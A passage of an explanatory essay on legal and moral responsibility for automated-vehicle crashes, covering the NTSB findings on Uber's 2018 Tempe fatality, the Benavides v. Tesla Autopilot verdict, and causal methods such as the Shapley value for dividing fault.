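The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, explains why the predictions were so poor. The software predicted an object's goal from its label, so it normally expected a vehicle or bicycle in a lane to continue along that lane. It then refined the prediction using the object's earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever the label changed. It assigned no goal to an object labelled "other" and treated it as stationary. As a result, although Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time, the software repeatedly treated her as a new object that was either standing still or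 travelling parallel to the car.

At 1.2 seconds the software registered an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation that needed braking harder than 0.71 g (71% of gravitational acceleration) or a very abrupt change in braking. Uber had programmed the car to hold off braking for one second in such cases because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the backup driver time to act, but no alarm alerted the driver that it had begun. The car covered about 60 feet during that second.

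After the pause, the car would brake as hard as Uber's limits allowed only if that would prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow gently, even if braking hard would make the impact less severe. The alarm therefore came 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The car had already lost some speed by then, but only because of a right turn planned for the next junction.

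Vasquez had looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up again about one second before it.

### Learned behaviour or an omission

Some of the car's behaviour was probably learned. The NTSB notes that developers of automated driving rely on machine learning and should expect errors from it, and it is hard to imagine a programmer writing a rule that would classify a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle within three seconds. Nobody could have predicted that exact sequence of labels. But Uber designed how the software responded to them, including the deletion of an object's history and the one-second pause.

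The NTSB found that Uber's software never identified Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was away from a crosswalk and the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software could, however, recognise pedestrians, and it could predict that one would cross in the middle of a block if it kept the same label on her for long enough to measure her movement. But it had no built-in assumption that a person might want to cross there.

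Uber's staff knew that people jaywalked. Backup drivers trained on a closed course with motorised dummies, some of which simulated jaywalkers, and drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers on the road. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Where Herzberg crossed, decorative brickwork on the central reservation looked like a footpath, and four signs prohibited pedestrians from crossing.

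This looks like scattered knowledge, as with the delivery robot, rather than a case like the rover's hole on Mars. The people who trained the drivers knew about jaywalkers, and the engineers could have known how the software would treat one. If the two groups had shared this information, they could have predicted this kind of collision. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote that the sequence of events was "predictable except for the exact time and place".

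The remedy was also fairly ordinary. After the crash, Uber changed the software to treat crossing mid-block as a possible goal for pedestrians and to keep an object's history when its label changed. When Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, the car recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 290 feet away and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber was testing its own repair, so the result is weak evidence that the repair would have worked that night, but it more strongly suggests that engineers could have dealt with the problem if asked.

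Asking them would have been a safety team's job, but Uber's self-driving group, with more than 1,000 employees, had no safety department. Its head of operations also served as safety manager but had no experience in safety management. The NTSB accepts that test systems will fail. An engineer might add that they are incomplete by definition, and that companies test to discover what they have left out. The NTSB's complaint is that a developer who expects failures on a public road needs several independent ways of stopping a failure from hurting anyone, and that Uber had removed some of the ones it had.

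### Three safeguards

Volvo built the car with collision warning and automatic braking systems that could detect pedestrians. Uber switched them off whenever its own software was driving, because its radar used the same frequencies as Volvo's and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But the British organisation Thatcham Research got a similar result on a test track, where a standard XC90 either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and left Volvo's system on.

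The second safeguard was another employee in the car. Until the autumn of 2017, one employee watched the road while the other recorded problems on a laptop. Uber then gave both tasks to the backup driver, who recorded problems on a dashboard tablet. This let the company run more cars. Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022), a feature on the case, reports that Uber says cost was not a factor. It also reports that Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed executives and lawyers five days before the crash, urging them to put the second person back and cut the number of cars.

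A camera in each car filmed the backup driver, but supervisors rarely looked at the footage, and Uber could not document how often they did. Vasquez's supervisor did not report watching any of hers.

The NTSB reported all this in a list of findings and a much shorter statement of cause. The table shows where each factor appears ("backup driver" replaces the agency's term, "vehicle operator").

| Person, organisation or decision | Finding | Place in the statement of cause |
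|---|---|---|
| Backup driver | She failed to monitor the road and the automation because of her phone; an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity | Probable cause |
| Uber's risk assessment | Uber did not adequately manage known limits of its software, including its handling of pedestrians crossing mid-block | Contributing factor |
| Uber's oversight of staff | Uber rarely used the means it had to check on drivers, and did too little about their predictable loss of attention | Contributing factor |
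| Removal of the second employee | This gave the remaining driver more to do and took away a safeguard | Not named separately |
| Disabled Volvo braking | This took away a safeguard that Uber's own system did not fully replace | Not named separately |
| Pedestrian | Herzberg broke state law by crossing where she did, possibly because methamphetamine had impaired her judgment | Further factor |
| State of Arizona | The state had no process for reviewing the safety of tests before they began | Further factor |

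The phrase "probable cause" makes Vasquez's part in the crash look larger than the findings do. Most of the findings concern Uber, and the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not made safety its top priority. Visual Expert, a site that publishes analyses of human factors in accidents, argues that the board's conclusion contradicts its own discussion of how badly people supervise automation. The contradiction may be less stark, since the board named Uber's failure to deal with this problem as a contributing factor. But ranking a probable cause above contributing factors was easy to read as a verdict, and a news report of Vasquez's sentencing in 2023 summarised it as a finding that she was the main cause.

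### Who paid and who went to court

Wired reports that ten days after the crash, Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter for a sum that the daughter put in the low millions of dollars. It later settled with Herzberg's parents and son. Fortune (2018) pointed out that Uber thereby avoided a civil trial that could have set a precedent on liability for autonomous cars. The payments do not show that Uber accepted blame for its software, because as Vasquez's employer it had reason to settle even if she alone had been careless.

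The criminal case took longer. Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had once joined Uber in a public safety campaign, so they asked neighbouring Yavapai County to decide on charges. In a March 2019 letter, Yavapai County Attorney Polk (2019) wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that the office gave no further reasons. Polk returned the case to Maricopa County and recommended that an expert work out what the person in the driving seat would or should have seen.

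In 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez, and nobody else, for negligent homicide. She faced four to eight years in prison. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). Her lawyer had asked for six months of unsupervised probation, arguing that a crash was only a matter of time because Uber had put her in the car without a second employee.

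Herzberg's daughter also sued the state of Arizona for negligence. The state argued in part that Uber was liable for its employee's acts, and the suit was dismissed.

Uber compensated the family, but Vasquez was the only person convicted of a crime. Wired reports that during the investigation, an Uber programme manager told the lead detective in a recorded call that Vasquez might take too much of the blame. The manager described the company as "very clever about liability as opposed to being smart about responsibility".

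### The case against Vasquez

There is a serious case for blaming the backup driver. Her job was almost entirely to watch the road, and Uber had trained her for at least three weeks to do it. The rules banned phones. She could take control at any moment by touching the brake or the wheel. The car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes, and she spent 34% of that time, more than ten minutes, looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. Earlier in the trip, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds. A streaming service's records show that her account was playing a television programme throughout the trip.

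The backup driver also had time to prevent the crash. When the car came out of a bend, 3.9 seconds before the impact, Herzberg was entering the lane next to it, where anyone watching the road could see her. The NTSB calculated that a driver who braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped short of her. The Tempe police went further and called the crash "entirely avoidable". One of their tests deserves some caution, because the officer who spotted a stand-in for Herzberg from 637 feet was driving at 5 mph and knew to look for someone.

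Vasquez disputed part of this. Her lawyers said the programme was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she read work messages on a company phone on her knee. She had earlier told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been using the dashboard tablet, but the tablet's records show no use at the time. Because she pleaded guilty, no trial settled which account was true. If she was reading work messages, some of the blame would shift to Uber, although she would still not have been watching the road.

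The evidence on *automation complacency* counts in Vasquez's favour. People who supervise an automated system tend to stop paying proper attention because it so rarely goes wrong. The NTSB cites research on this effect in air traffic control, aviation and industrial monitoring, and had found it in earlier crashes of partly automated cars. The effect gets worse as the system improves, since one that fails every few minutes keeps its supervisor alert. Vasquez had completed this route 73 times with the software driving. On the night of the crash, the car prompted her to take over once in 39 minutes on public roads.

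Google had seen the same thing in 2013. Wired reports that employees testing its cars on their way to work had been told to watch the road, but they typed on their phones, curled their eyelashes and fell asleep. Google stopped the experiment within weeks. Uber had also caught 18 backup drivers breaking its phone rule in less than a year, even though it seldom checked. It fired nine and retrained nine. One of those fired, Adam Caplinger, had reported himself for taking a photograph at a red light. Managers then showed him footage of himself still typing after the car had moved off, which he did not remember doing.

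Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* raises the question of whether it is reasonable to expect Vasquez, or anyone, to respond instantly in such a situation. It surely isn't, but an attentive driver would have had between two and four seconds. It is harder to expect anyone to stay attentive after months of loops in which almost nothing happens. Complacency explains a wandering gaze well, but it is a weaker excuse for starting a television programme before the drive, if that is what she was watching. Flavio Beltran, another driver whom Uber fired over a photograph, told Wired that her conduct went far beyond his own.

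### A crumple zone with a guilty person in it

Madeleine Clare Elish took the term "moral crumple zone" from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology and its makers, because the nearest person absorbs the blame.

Tempe fits the idea in some respects. Prosecutors charged only Vasquez, who had no say in the disabled brakes, the one-second pause, the missing alarm or the empty seat beside her. Uber relied mainly on her to make up for its software's known weaknesses, while making her less likely to succeed. But the company was only partly protected. It lost permission to test in Arizona and closed its operation there, and federal investigators criticized it heavily in public. It faced no criminal charge, however, and a month after prosecutors announced this, its self-driving division received a $1 billion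 investment.

Elish's idea works best for someone who had little control. In that respect it fits Vasquez poorly, because she could have stopped the car. Her ten minutes of looking down also make it hard to call her a mere scapegoat.

It seems more accurate to say that a guilty person can also serve as a crumple zone. Her carelessness does not reduce the blame on whoever decided that one unsupervised person was enough. On this view, the mistake in Tempe was to treat her fault as if it settled the matter. Part of the reason may be that her duty was so clear. Uber's written procedures required her to watch the road, and a camera recorded her failing to do it. Nobody in particular had the duty to ask what the software would do about jaywalkers, so a prosecutor could not easily accuse any individual of neglecting it. A company that leaves its safety duties vague may make its managers harder to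 blame than its drivers, which would give it an incentive to keep those duties vague.

### Experiments on blaming people and machines

The outcome in Tempe might reflect the judgment of only one prosecutor's office. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people generally judge this way. Participants read short stories in which a car with a main driver and a standby driver kills a pedestrian. Either driver could be a person or a machine. In some stories, only the standby driver makes a mistake, by taking over from a main driver who is on a safe course and swerving into the pedestrian. In others, which are closer to Tempe, both make a mistake, because the main driver heads for the pedestrian and the standby driver fails to step in.

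The participants then rated how much each driver was to blame for the death and how much each had caused it. The answers to the two questions hardly differed, so the researchers combined them. They also combined ratings of the car with ratings of its manufacturer. Their main analyses covered 786 people in the first study, 382 in the second and 586 in the third.

When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver, and the amount of blame did not differ significantly between humans and machines. In the first study, the regression estimates were about 82 points of blame for a machine that made a mistake and about 86 for a person who did, compared with roughly 20 for a driver who had done nothing wrong.

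The pattern changed when both drivers made mistakes. In the second study, when a machine drove and a person supervised, as in Tempe, the machine averaged 59.5 points of blame and the person about 70. A fully autonomous car that made the same mistake with nobody supervising it averaged 75.6, so the presence of a human who also failed reduced the machine's blame by about 16 points. Participants rated the human and machine drivers as equally competent, so lower expectations of machines don't explain the reduction. The difference between people and machines disappeared in the third study, where drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five.

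IO+'s *Drivers of automated vehicles are blamed for crashes they cannot reasonably avoid* describes a TU Delft study in which people also put most of the blame on the human driver of a partly automated car, even when that driver could not reasonably have prevented the crash. This is closer to Elish's original idea than the Tempe case is.

These results make the public reaction to Vasquez less surprising, but they do not fully explain the legal outcome. In the experiments, the machine and its maker still received most of the blame they would have received with no human in the car, whereas in Arizona nobody at Uber was charged. The stories also described only driving decisions, and participants might have judged a company more harshly if they had learned that it had switched off one braking system and removed a second employee.

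Awad and colleagues worry mainly that jurors will blame the machine less whenever a human also made a mistake. Damages awards would then put too little pressure on manufacturers to fix the machine, and the researchers suggest that federal safety rules may have to supply that pressure instead. The Tempe case did not test this prediction. Uber settled and Vasquez pleaded guilty, so no trial jury decided how much of Herzberg's death was due to each of them.

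## Benavides v. Tesla: a jury divides the fault between driver and manufacturer

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami divided responsibility for a death between a driver who wasn't watching the road and the company whose software was helping him drive. It assigned 67% to the driver, George McGee, and 33% to Tesla. Insurance Journal reports that this was the first federal jury verdict on a fatal accident involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. No jury had to make such a decision after the crash in Tempe. Uber had trained Vasquez and paid her to supervise its car, whereas McGee was a customer who had owned his for three months.

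### A dropped phone on Card Sound Road

On 25 April 2019, McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home to Key Largo, Florida, from his office about 100 miles away. Autopilot combined Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, with a cruise control that adjusts to traffic. The industry classes it as a Level 2 system, meaning that it can steer and control speed but the driver must supervise it constantly. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, McGee was on the phone to an airline, trying to book a flight, when he dropped the phone and bent down for it. He was also pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control and took the car to 62 mph in a 45 mph zone.

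The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

The fullest account of the evidence is the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), in which Judge Beth Bloom decided which claims could go to trial. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it did not brake or sound an alarm. About a minute before the crash, the dashboard had displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake while McGee was overriding it. Autopilot shut off 1.65 seconds before the impact, with only a visual alert. McGee admitted that he could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away if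 he had been looking.

Benavides Leon's family and Angulo also sued McGee, who settled for an undisclosed sum. Tesla was therefore the only defendant at the trial, but the jury still had to decide how much of the fault was McGee's.

### The roads Autopilot was designed for

A driving system's *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which it is designed to work, such as the type of road, the weather and the time of day. Tesla's manual said Autosteer was for highways and limited-access roads and should not be used where there might be cyclists or pedestrians. Card Sound Road is an undivided two-lane road with junctions, where people often walk and vehicles often stop at the roadside. The car still let McGee use Autopilot there.

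A design domain is the set of conditions in which a developer has reason to trust the system. No developer can list every situation a car will meet, but it can list these conditions and keep the system from operating in any others. Using software to enforce such a boundary by location is called geofencing.

The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot was defective because Tesla left the driver to decide in which conditions to use it. In 2017, after an earlier fatal Autopilot crash, the NTSB had recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Cadillac's Super Cruise already had such a limit in 2019.

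In its motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) replied that industry guidance left it to the driver to decide where to use a Level 2 system. More than 70 models left that choice to the driver, and the Cadillac differed because it let drivers take their hands off the wheel. Geofencing would also have reduced the data Tesla collected for improving Autopilot.

Common practice is some evidence that a design was reasonable. But Tesla had ruled out this kind of road in its own manual, and the car could evidently detect when it was off a highway, because its cruise control was limited to 45 mph there. The point about data also helps the plaintiffs a little, because it means Tesla gained something from a use it had warned against.

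### Attention, braking and warnings

Autopilot monitored drivers' attention by checking for hands on the steering wheel. A driver who ignored its warnings got a "strikeout", which was supposed to disable Autosteer for the rest of the drive. McGee found that he could get it back by shifting the car into park and then into drive again. He had 23 strikeouts in three months, one of them on the trip that ended in the crash. The plaintiffs' expert Alan Moore said that Tesla should have locked drivers out for a week after three strikeouts.

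Tesla argued that McGee was in control because the car had detected his hands on the wheel throughout the last 20 seconds. This seems to help the plaintiffs more than Tesla. If a driver can pass the attention check while feeling around on the floor for a phone, the check doesn't measure attention. Tesla's better reply was that only four car models used cameras to watch the driver in 2019.

The plaintiffs' weakest theory was that the car should have braked or sounded an alarm for the Tahoe. Tesla said that no car on sale in 2019 would have stopped for the side of a vehicle outside its lane, at that speed and with the driver's foot on the accelerator, and that the plaintiffs never named one that would. Tesla also said that the software that detected the Tahoe was running in "shadow mode", which gathers data for future features but cannot control the car.

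On warnings, Tesla argued that everyone knows it is dangerous to drive without looking, but Bloom thought the question was instead whether people knew the danger of relying on Autopilot to prevent a collision. McGee testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes, and the name and Tesla's advertising could have given an ordinary buyer the same idea. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers thought the car could drive itself.

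The messages on the car's screen told drivers to hold the wheel and be ready to take over. Bloom noted that they did not mention injury or death, so they were closer to instructions than warnings. The manual did mention them, but McGee had never read it. In Florida, a driver's failure to read the manual normally defeats a claim for failure to warn. Bloom let the claim go ahead because the manual was only electronic, and a jury might find that Tesla had made it too hard to reach. Tesla later replied that McGee hadn't read the paper manuals for his other cars either.

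The plaintiffs suggested that mistakes in developing AI software might count as manufacturing defects, and asked Bloom to leave the question open because the technology was so new. She refused, and the claim failed, because nothing suggested that McGee's car departed from Tesla's own design. A manufacturing-defect claim over the delivery robot's learned shortcut would face the same obstacle.

### Whether the driver was the only cause

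Tesla's main defence was that McGee alone caused the crash, and it had a lot of evidence. McGee knew the road and the stop sign, and accepted that stopping was his job. Moore conceded that McGee could have dropped his phone and hit the Tahoe without Autopilot, and other drivers without Autopilot have run the same stop sign. Tesla also denied that automation had made McGee complacent. He was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, and Tesla argued that extra monitoring would not have changed that.

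The District Court held that an accident can have several legal causes, and that a legal cause doesn't have to be the main one. The plaintiffs had to show only that a defect was probably a substantial factor in the accident. Bloom found enough evidence for a jury to conclude that Autopilot's design had made McGee rely on it too much.

Nobody can know whether McGee would have reached for the phone in an ordinary car. Drivers of ordinary cars do reach for their phones, but they know that nothing else is steering. *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (Condon, 2025) reports that McGee told the court, "I trusted the technology too much." That is evidence of reliance, though he has an obvious reason to share the blame. The lockout has a stronger causal link to the crash than the other proposed changes, since a driver with 23 strikeouts would probably not have had Autopilot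 that day.

### What the victims could collect

The jury valued the losses at $129 million. Hanson Bridgett, a law firm, reports that $59 million of this was for the pain and suffering of Benavides Leon's parents. The other $70 million was for Angulo. The table applies the jury's percentages to each award.

| Claimant | Loss | Tesla's 33% | McGee's 67% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One parent | $35.00m | $11.55m | $23.45m |
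| Other parent | $24.00m | $7.92m | $16.08m |
| Angulo | $70.00m | $23.10m | $46.90m |
| Total | $129.00m | $42.57m | $86.43m |

Florida law made Tesla liable only for its own share of the damages. The legislature abolished joint and several liability for most injury cases in 2006, so that no defendant would have to pay another's share. The comparative fault statute, section 768.81, covers product liability as well as negligence, and lets a jury assign fault to someone who is not a defendant, such as McGee. If he settled for less than his $86.43 million share, as seems very likely for a private driver, the victims do not recover the difference.

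Under joint and several liability, the plaintiffs could have collected the whole $129 million from Tesla, normally minus whatever McGee had already paid. Tesla would then have carried the risk that McGee could not pay his share. Tesla could therefore have paid about three times as much in compensation for the same percentage of fault.

If McGee had been the one injured, with a loss of $70 million like Angulo's, he would have received $23.1 million. When the victims sued, Florida law reduced an injured person's damages by that person's share of the fault, however large. For suits filed after 24 March 2023, Florida law bars a plaintiff who is more than 50% at fault from recovering anything. Under that rule, McGee would receive $35 million if he were 50% at fault but nothing if he were 51% at fault.

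Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* notes that in most states, an injured driver would have recovered nothing with these percentages of fault. It adds that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver. In most such cases, then, a jury could find Autopilot partly to blame and Tesla would still pay nothing.

### Two hundred million dollars on one defendant

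The jury awarded $200 million in *punitive damages* against Tesla, which is money beyond compensation, meant to punish a defendant and deter others. Tesla's 33% share of the fault did not reduce this award, which made up 82% of what Tesla had to pay.

Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence for punitive damages, and in cases against carmakers its courts require a reckless disregard for life equivalent to manslaughter. In February 2025, a Florida appeals court refused to allow a punitive claim over another Autopilot death in *Tesla v. Banner* because the evidence did not meet this standard (Kuntz, 2025). Bloom let the *Benavides* claim proceed because its record was fuller, with evidence that Tesla knew of the danger, that other carmakers had avoided it and that Tesla could have fixed it. Tesla says that much of this basis for punitive damages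 was lost at trial, when Bloom ruled that the company's marketing and its handling of crash data could not support them.

Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) contrasts the award with the jury's finding that McGee was mainly responsible. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a company can bear a small share of the fault for one accident and still have knowingly exposed thousands of people to the same danger. The foundation's other argument, that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment, matters more.

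The percentages may still affect the size of the punitive award. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages. A cap based on Tesla's share would be $127.71 million and would cut the award by more than $72 million, while a cap based on the full loss would be $387 million and would leave it unchanged. Tesla supports the smaller figure with the example of a defendant 1% responsible for a $300,000 loss, who would owe $3,000 in compensation but could face $900,000 in punitive damages if the cap depended on the full loss. But a cap based on the defendant's share gets lower as the driver's behaviour gets worse, which would be strange when the complaint against the company is that its product encouraged drivers to behave badly.

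### What 67 and 33 measure

Causation alone can't explain the split. On the plaintiffs' account, the crash would have been prevented if either McGee had looked up or Tesla had locked him out of Autopilot. Both failures were therefore necessary, and it makes little sense to call one twice as necessary as the other, although researchers have proposed formulas for dividing causal responsibility.

The numbers make more sense as a comparison of blame. Most people would probably think that speeding through a stop sign while looking at the floor is worse than selling a car with a weak attention check. But the claims against Tesla were for strict liability, so the plaintiffs did not have to prove that anyone at the company was careless, and the jurors had to weigh the driver's recklessness against a product defect.

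Someone interested mainly in deterrence would ask who could most easily have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs' side accepted that in the last five seconds this was McGee rather than Tesla. Over the preceding three months it was arguably Tesla, which had recorded his strikeouts and could have changed the lockout for every driver at once.

Florida's statute requires a percentage for each party but gives no method for finding one. Tesla had no method either. It argued that McGee's share should have been "much closer to 100% than 67%". Under the standard Tesla cited, a court should order a new trial only if the percentages go against the manifest weight of the evidence. Shares of 20% or 45% for Tesla might have passed that test just as well, and at $1.29 million per percentage point, the difference between them is more than $32 million.

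The jurors also heard evidence that had little to do with the cause of the crash. The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding data from the car, and their lawyers spoke of its "consciousness of guilt". Tesla said it had made an honest mistake. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that in October 2025 Bloom sanctioned the company for "willful" violations, after an independent researcher recovered data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist. Companies should have a strong reason to hand over such evidence, but if the jury raised Tesla's share of the fault because it believed Tesla had hidden data, it was punishing the company's conduct after the crash.

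Tesla's 33% share of the fault is consistent with the finding by Awad and colleagues that people blame a machine less when a human has also made a mistake. But one verdict can't confirm that finding, because nobody knows what this jury would have decided if the driver had been more careful. The $200 million in punitive damages shows that a jury can put heavy pressure on a manufacturer even when it assigns most of the fault to the driver.

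### The appeal

Condon reports that Tesla rejected a $60 million settlement offer, although it had settled many similar cases. On 20 February 2026, Bloom refused to set the verdict aside, saying that the trial evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida.

In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla, asking the court to enter judgment for the company or order a new trial. If the court upheld liability, they wanted it to remove the punitive damages or limit them to three times Tesla's share of the compensation. Electrek also reports that a Florida bill to limit the liability of makers of such driving systems died in committee in March 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), a web page on the case, lists the appeal as pending.

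Business groups also joined in, including a trade association for home, car and business insurers. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), they argue that a carmaker is not an insurer against every injury its products cause. They say the verdict penalises Tesla for offering one safety feature without adding several more, and that companies will respond by offering fewer. This is a good argument against the braking theory, since a maker that offered no automatic braking would have avoided it. It is much weaker against geofencing and longer lockouts, which would only have restricted a feature Tesla already sold.

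### Misuse that Tesla foresaw

The verdict is only a partial guide to cases where nobody foresaw the behaviour, because Tesla had foreseen this misuse. Tesla said in its motion that its engineers considered, while developing Autopilot, that drivers might stop paying attention or use it on roads outside the recommended environment. Tesla offered this as evidence of care, but it also makes it hard to call McGee's conduct a surprise. The main changes the plaintiffs wanted, a geofence and a longer lockout, were ordinary written rules, so the plaintiffs did not have to show that Autopilot had learned anything wrong.

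Under the same reasoning, a developer can still be liable for a surprising accident outside the design domain. Suppose the delivery robot's manual had said "sidewalks and crosswalks only", but its software let it enter the service yard. The worker's lawyers could argue that the developer knew the robot might leave the places it was designed for and could have prevented this. They would not have to show that anyone predicted the yard, the door or the crates.

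If the robot does something unexpected on an ordinary sidewalk, *Benavides* helps the victim much less. Florida has two tests for a defective design. Under the first, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use. The machine's behaviour apparently need not be foreseeable, so a robot that suddenly swerved into a pedestrian might fail this test even if its developer had no warning. Under the second, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a *foreseeable* risk. The developer can answer that nobody foresaw the swerve, and the victim must then persuade the court to define the risk more broadly, as the risk that a robot on a sidewalk will hit someone.

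## Calculating shares: causal responsibility and accident costs

The jurors in *Benavides* had to choose their percentages without a method. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes that a new Colorado law requires a similar comparison between AI developers and deployers in some discrimination cases.

They also tested how people make such comparisons by asking 199 Americans to act as mock jurors in invented cases where generative AI contributed to an accidental harm. The participants answered yes-or-no questions about each party, such as whether it helped cause the harm and whether it could have prevented it, and then divided the fault in percentages. When a participant's answers counted more heavily against one party than another, that party got at least as large a share in 84% of comparisons. But when the answers about two parties were identical,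 their shares were within 10 points of each other only 37% of the time, compared with 27% if the shares had been shuffled at random. Yes-or-no answers are crude, so some of these parties may have differed in ways the answers didn't capture. Still, people seem to be much better at ranking the parties than at assigning percentages.

Two approaches are more systematic. One is to calculate how far the harm depended on what each party did. The other, from economics, is to find the liability rule that minimises the combined cost of accidents and their prevention.

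### Counting the changes

The usual legal test of causation is whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. This test works badly when there are more causes than necessary. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, no single vote made the difference, so on this test no voter caused the victory.

Chockler and Halpern (2018), in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a party's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before that party's conduct decided the outcome. Anyone who was not a cause scores 0. In a 6–5 election, each winning vote is already decisive, so k is 0 and each winning voter scores 1. In an 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote was decisive, so each voter scores 1/6.

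The same count works for the delivery robot. Suppose the developer failed to restrict it to public streets, the operator failed to mark the yard as a no-go area, and the customer carelessly asked for delivery at the rear door. If avoiding any one of these failures would have kept the robot out of the yard, all three were necessary for the harm, and each party scores 1.

Suppose instead that any one failure was enough. The developer's route planner preferred the yard, the operator's map showed it as a public street, and the customer put the address pin in the middle of the yard. Correcting any one mistake would have changed nothing unless somebody had also corrected the other two, so k is 2 and each party scores 1/3.

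The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides a total among the members of a group. Applied to an accident, the method treats the failures as occurring one at a time, assigns the whole harm to the party whose failure brings it about, and averages the result over every possible order. Three parties can fail in six orders. The method assigns the harm to the last party to fail if the harm requires all three failures, and to the first if any one failure is enough. Each party is last in two of the six orders and first in two, so each party's share is 1/3 in both cases.

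The table adds a case in which the harm needed the developer's failure and at least one of the other two.

| What the harm needed | Degrees of responsibility (developer, operator, user) | Sum | Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three failures | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Any one failure | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| The developer's and one other | 1, 1/2, 1/2 | 2 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |

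Shares of damages must add to one, but degrees of responsibility need not, because several people can each have been able to prevent the same accident. If a court used three responsibility scores of 1 as shares of a $100,000 loss, it would collect $300,000. The scores fit Kiener's idea of answerability better, since he holds that two people can each be answerable for the whole of a crash.

A court could scale the scores to add to one, but this doesn't always produce the Shapley shares. In the table's last case, scaling would make the developer pay $50,000 of a $100,000 loss, while its Shapley share would be about $67,000. The facts of the accident don't determine which is right. The Shapley value has some attractive formal properties, which *MACIE* (2025) lists in presenting a method for analysing groups of AI agents. The shares add to the total, equal contributors get equal shares, a party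 that contributes nothing gets nothing, and when two problems are combined, each party's share is the sum of its shares in the two.

*MACIE* compares the outcome when some agents follow their learned behaviour with the outcome when they follow a baseline. This could help divide responsibility among the dozen robots that blocked the supermarket's rear exit, but someone has to choose the baseline. The same robot may look harmful if the baseline is taking the street, but harmless if the baseline is stopping in the doorway.

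The calculation also grows quickly with the number of parties. Ten parties can fail in 3,628,800 different orders. *Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation* (2026) provides weights for harm that spreads along chains. These weights match the Shapley value and are quick to compute even for large problems.

### What the scores leave out

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports experiments in which a modified version of the degree of responsibility predicted people's judgments of responsibility within groups better than a simple but-for test did. That doesn't make the measure a good basis for dividing accident costs, because the result depends on how someone models the accident, and in a lawsuit each side would hire an expert to model it differently.

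Chockler and Halpern's example shows how much this can matter. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits it first. Her degree of responsibility is 1 if the model includes a scenario in which Billy throws and misses, and 1/2 if the model excludes that scenario because Billy never misses.

Shapley shares also depend on the number of parties. If the harm required all three failures, and the developer's failure was in fact two, one by the developer and one by its data supplier, each of the four parties bears 1/4 of the loss. The developer and the supplier together bear half the loss instead of a third, although the accident is the same.

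Neither calculation depends on how badly anyone behaved. If the crash in *Benavides* required both McGee's failure and Tesla's, the Shapley split would be 50–50, however reckless his driving was. *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) shows how to include fault. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of US law, proposes dividing damages first by causation and then by responsibility, and the paper argues that a weighted Shapley value does the same.

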